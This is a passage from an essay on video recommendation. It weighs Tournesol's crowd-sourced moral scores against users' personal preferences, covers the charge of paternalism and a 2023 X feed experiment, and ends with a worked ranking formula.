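Counting up personal settings wouldn't recover that opinion. If 1,000 people mark the animation "not interested", some may already know the material, some may dislike cartoons, and some may think it misleads people. Only the last group's reason supports recommending it less widely, and the platform can't tell the groups apart. Conversely, viewers who enjoy a clip that mocks immigrants may ask for more, while the people it degrades may never see it and so never mark it "not interested".

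Feeds also have effects that no individual user can control. As Milli and colleagues point out, writers learn what succeeds and produce more of it. One person's choice of a calmer feed therefore does little to change what there is to read. If nearly everyone else's feed rewards insults, that person will be choosing from posts written for those feeds.

The studies of Twitter and X are therefore evidence about personal wishes. They show that people's answers differ from their behaviour, which supports asking them, but they provide no evidence that a ranking built on moral preferences, in Tournesol's sense, would be good for viewers. The result about political sides suggests that personal wishes and moral preferences could differ sharply. A left-wing user who wants no right-wing posts in her own feed might well agree that the public should hear from both sides. An experiment could test this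 by asking the same people both questions about the same posts.

Researchers could also use Tournesol's browser extension to study how its recommendations affect viewers. With users' consent, the extension could show its recommendations to a random half of them and leave YouTube's home page unchanged for the rest. A month later, researchers could ask both groups which videos they were glad to have watched, and test what they had learned about the subjects covered. Satisfaction alone would be a poor measure, for the reason YouTube gives in its flat-Earth example.

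### Is a collective score paternalistic?

If a platform used collective scores in its default feed, it might show a vaccine explainer to a viewer who has said she wants comedy, because strangers think people should watch more such videos. She could reasonably object that she is an adult, that the strangers know nothing about her, and that how she spends her evening is none of their business.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe cases in which central decisions serve some users badly. Some people want to avoid unreliable posts altogether, while others want to see what their relatives believe so they can discuss it with them. Members of minority groups who repeat racist abuse to expose it report that platforms mistake their posts for hate speech. A global score for each video can't reflect such differences.

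The usual reply is that every default ranking already reflects a choice. Ranking by engagement favours whatever provokes a reaction, and ranking by date favours people who post often. These choices can affect users' political opinions. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted their opinions in a conservative direction on some subjects, including the war in Ukraine. Switching them the other way had no comparable effect. A company that declines to use collective scores still influences its users, but it has consulted far fewer people about how it does so.

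This reply refutes the idea that the present feed simply gives people what they want, but it doesn't show that Tournesol's contributors have any special claim to choose the replacement. They are volunteers, most of them probably French-speaking, and a viewer in Brazil may see little difference between their preferences and those of a company in California. The reply would be stronger if the contributors resembled the people whose feeds they influenced.

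The complaint of paternalism, meaning that someone's choice is overridden for her own good, also fits some judgements better than others. It is fair when contributors mark down a comedy because they think people should watch something more improving. If they mark down a clip because it encourages viewers to harass a teacher, they are trying to protect the teacher, so the viewer's right to choose is a much weaker objection. Tournesol's main question covers both kinds of reason and doesn't record which one a contributor had in mind.

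In its present form, Tournesol has a good answer to the charge, because people choose to install the extension and can set their own weights for the criteria. The difficulty would arise if YouTube adopted the scores for everyone, or if a government required it to. Even then, a platform could combine the two kinds of preference by ranking videos according to

personal score + k × global score

where k sets the influence of the collective judgement. Suppose a comedy has a personal score of 8 for this viewer and a global score of 0.1, while the vaccine explainer has 5 and 0.6. With k at 2, the comedy leads by 8.2 to 6.2, and with k at 10, the explainer leads by 11 to 9. Letting her choose k, including zero, would answer most of her complaint about the vaccine video. It would do nothing for the teacher, who needs other people's feeds to change.
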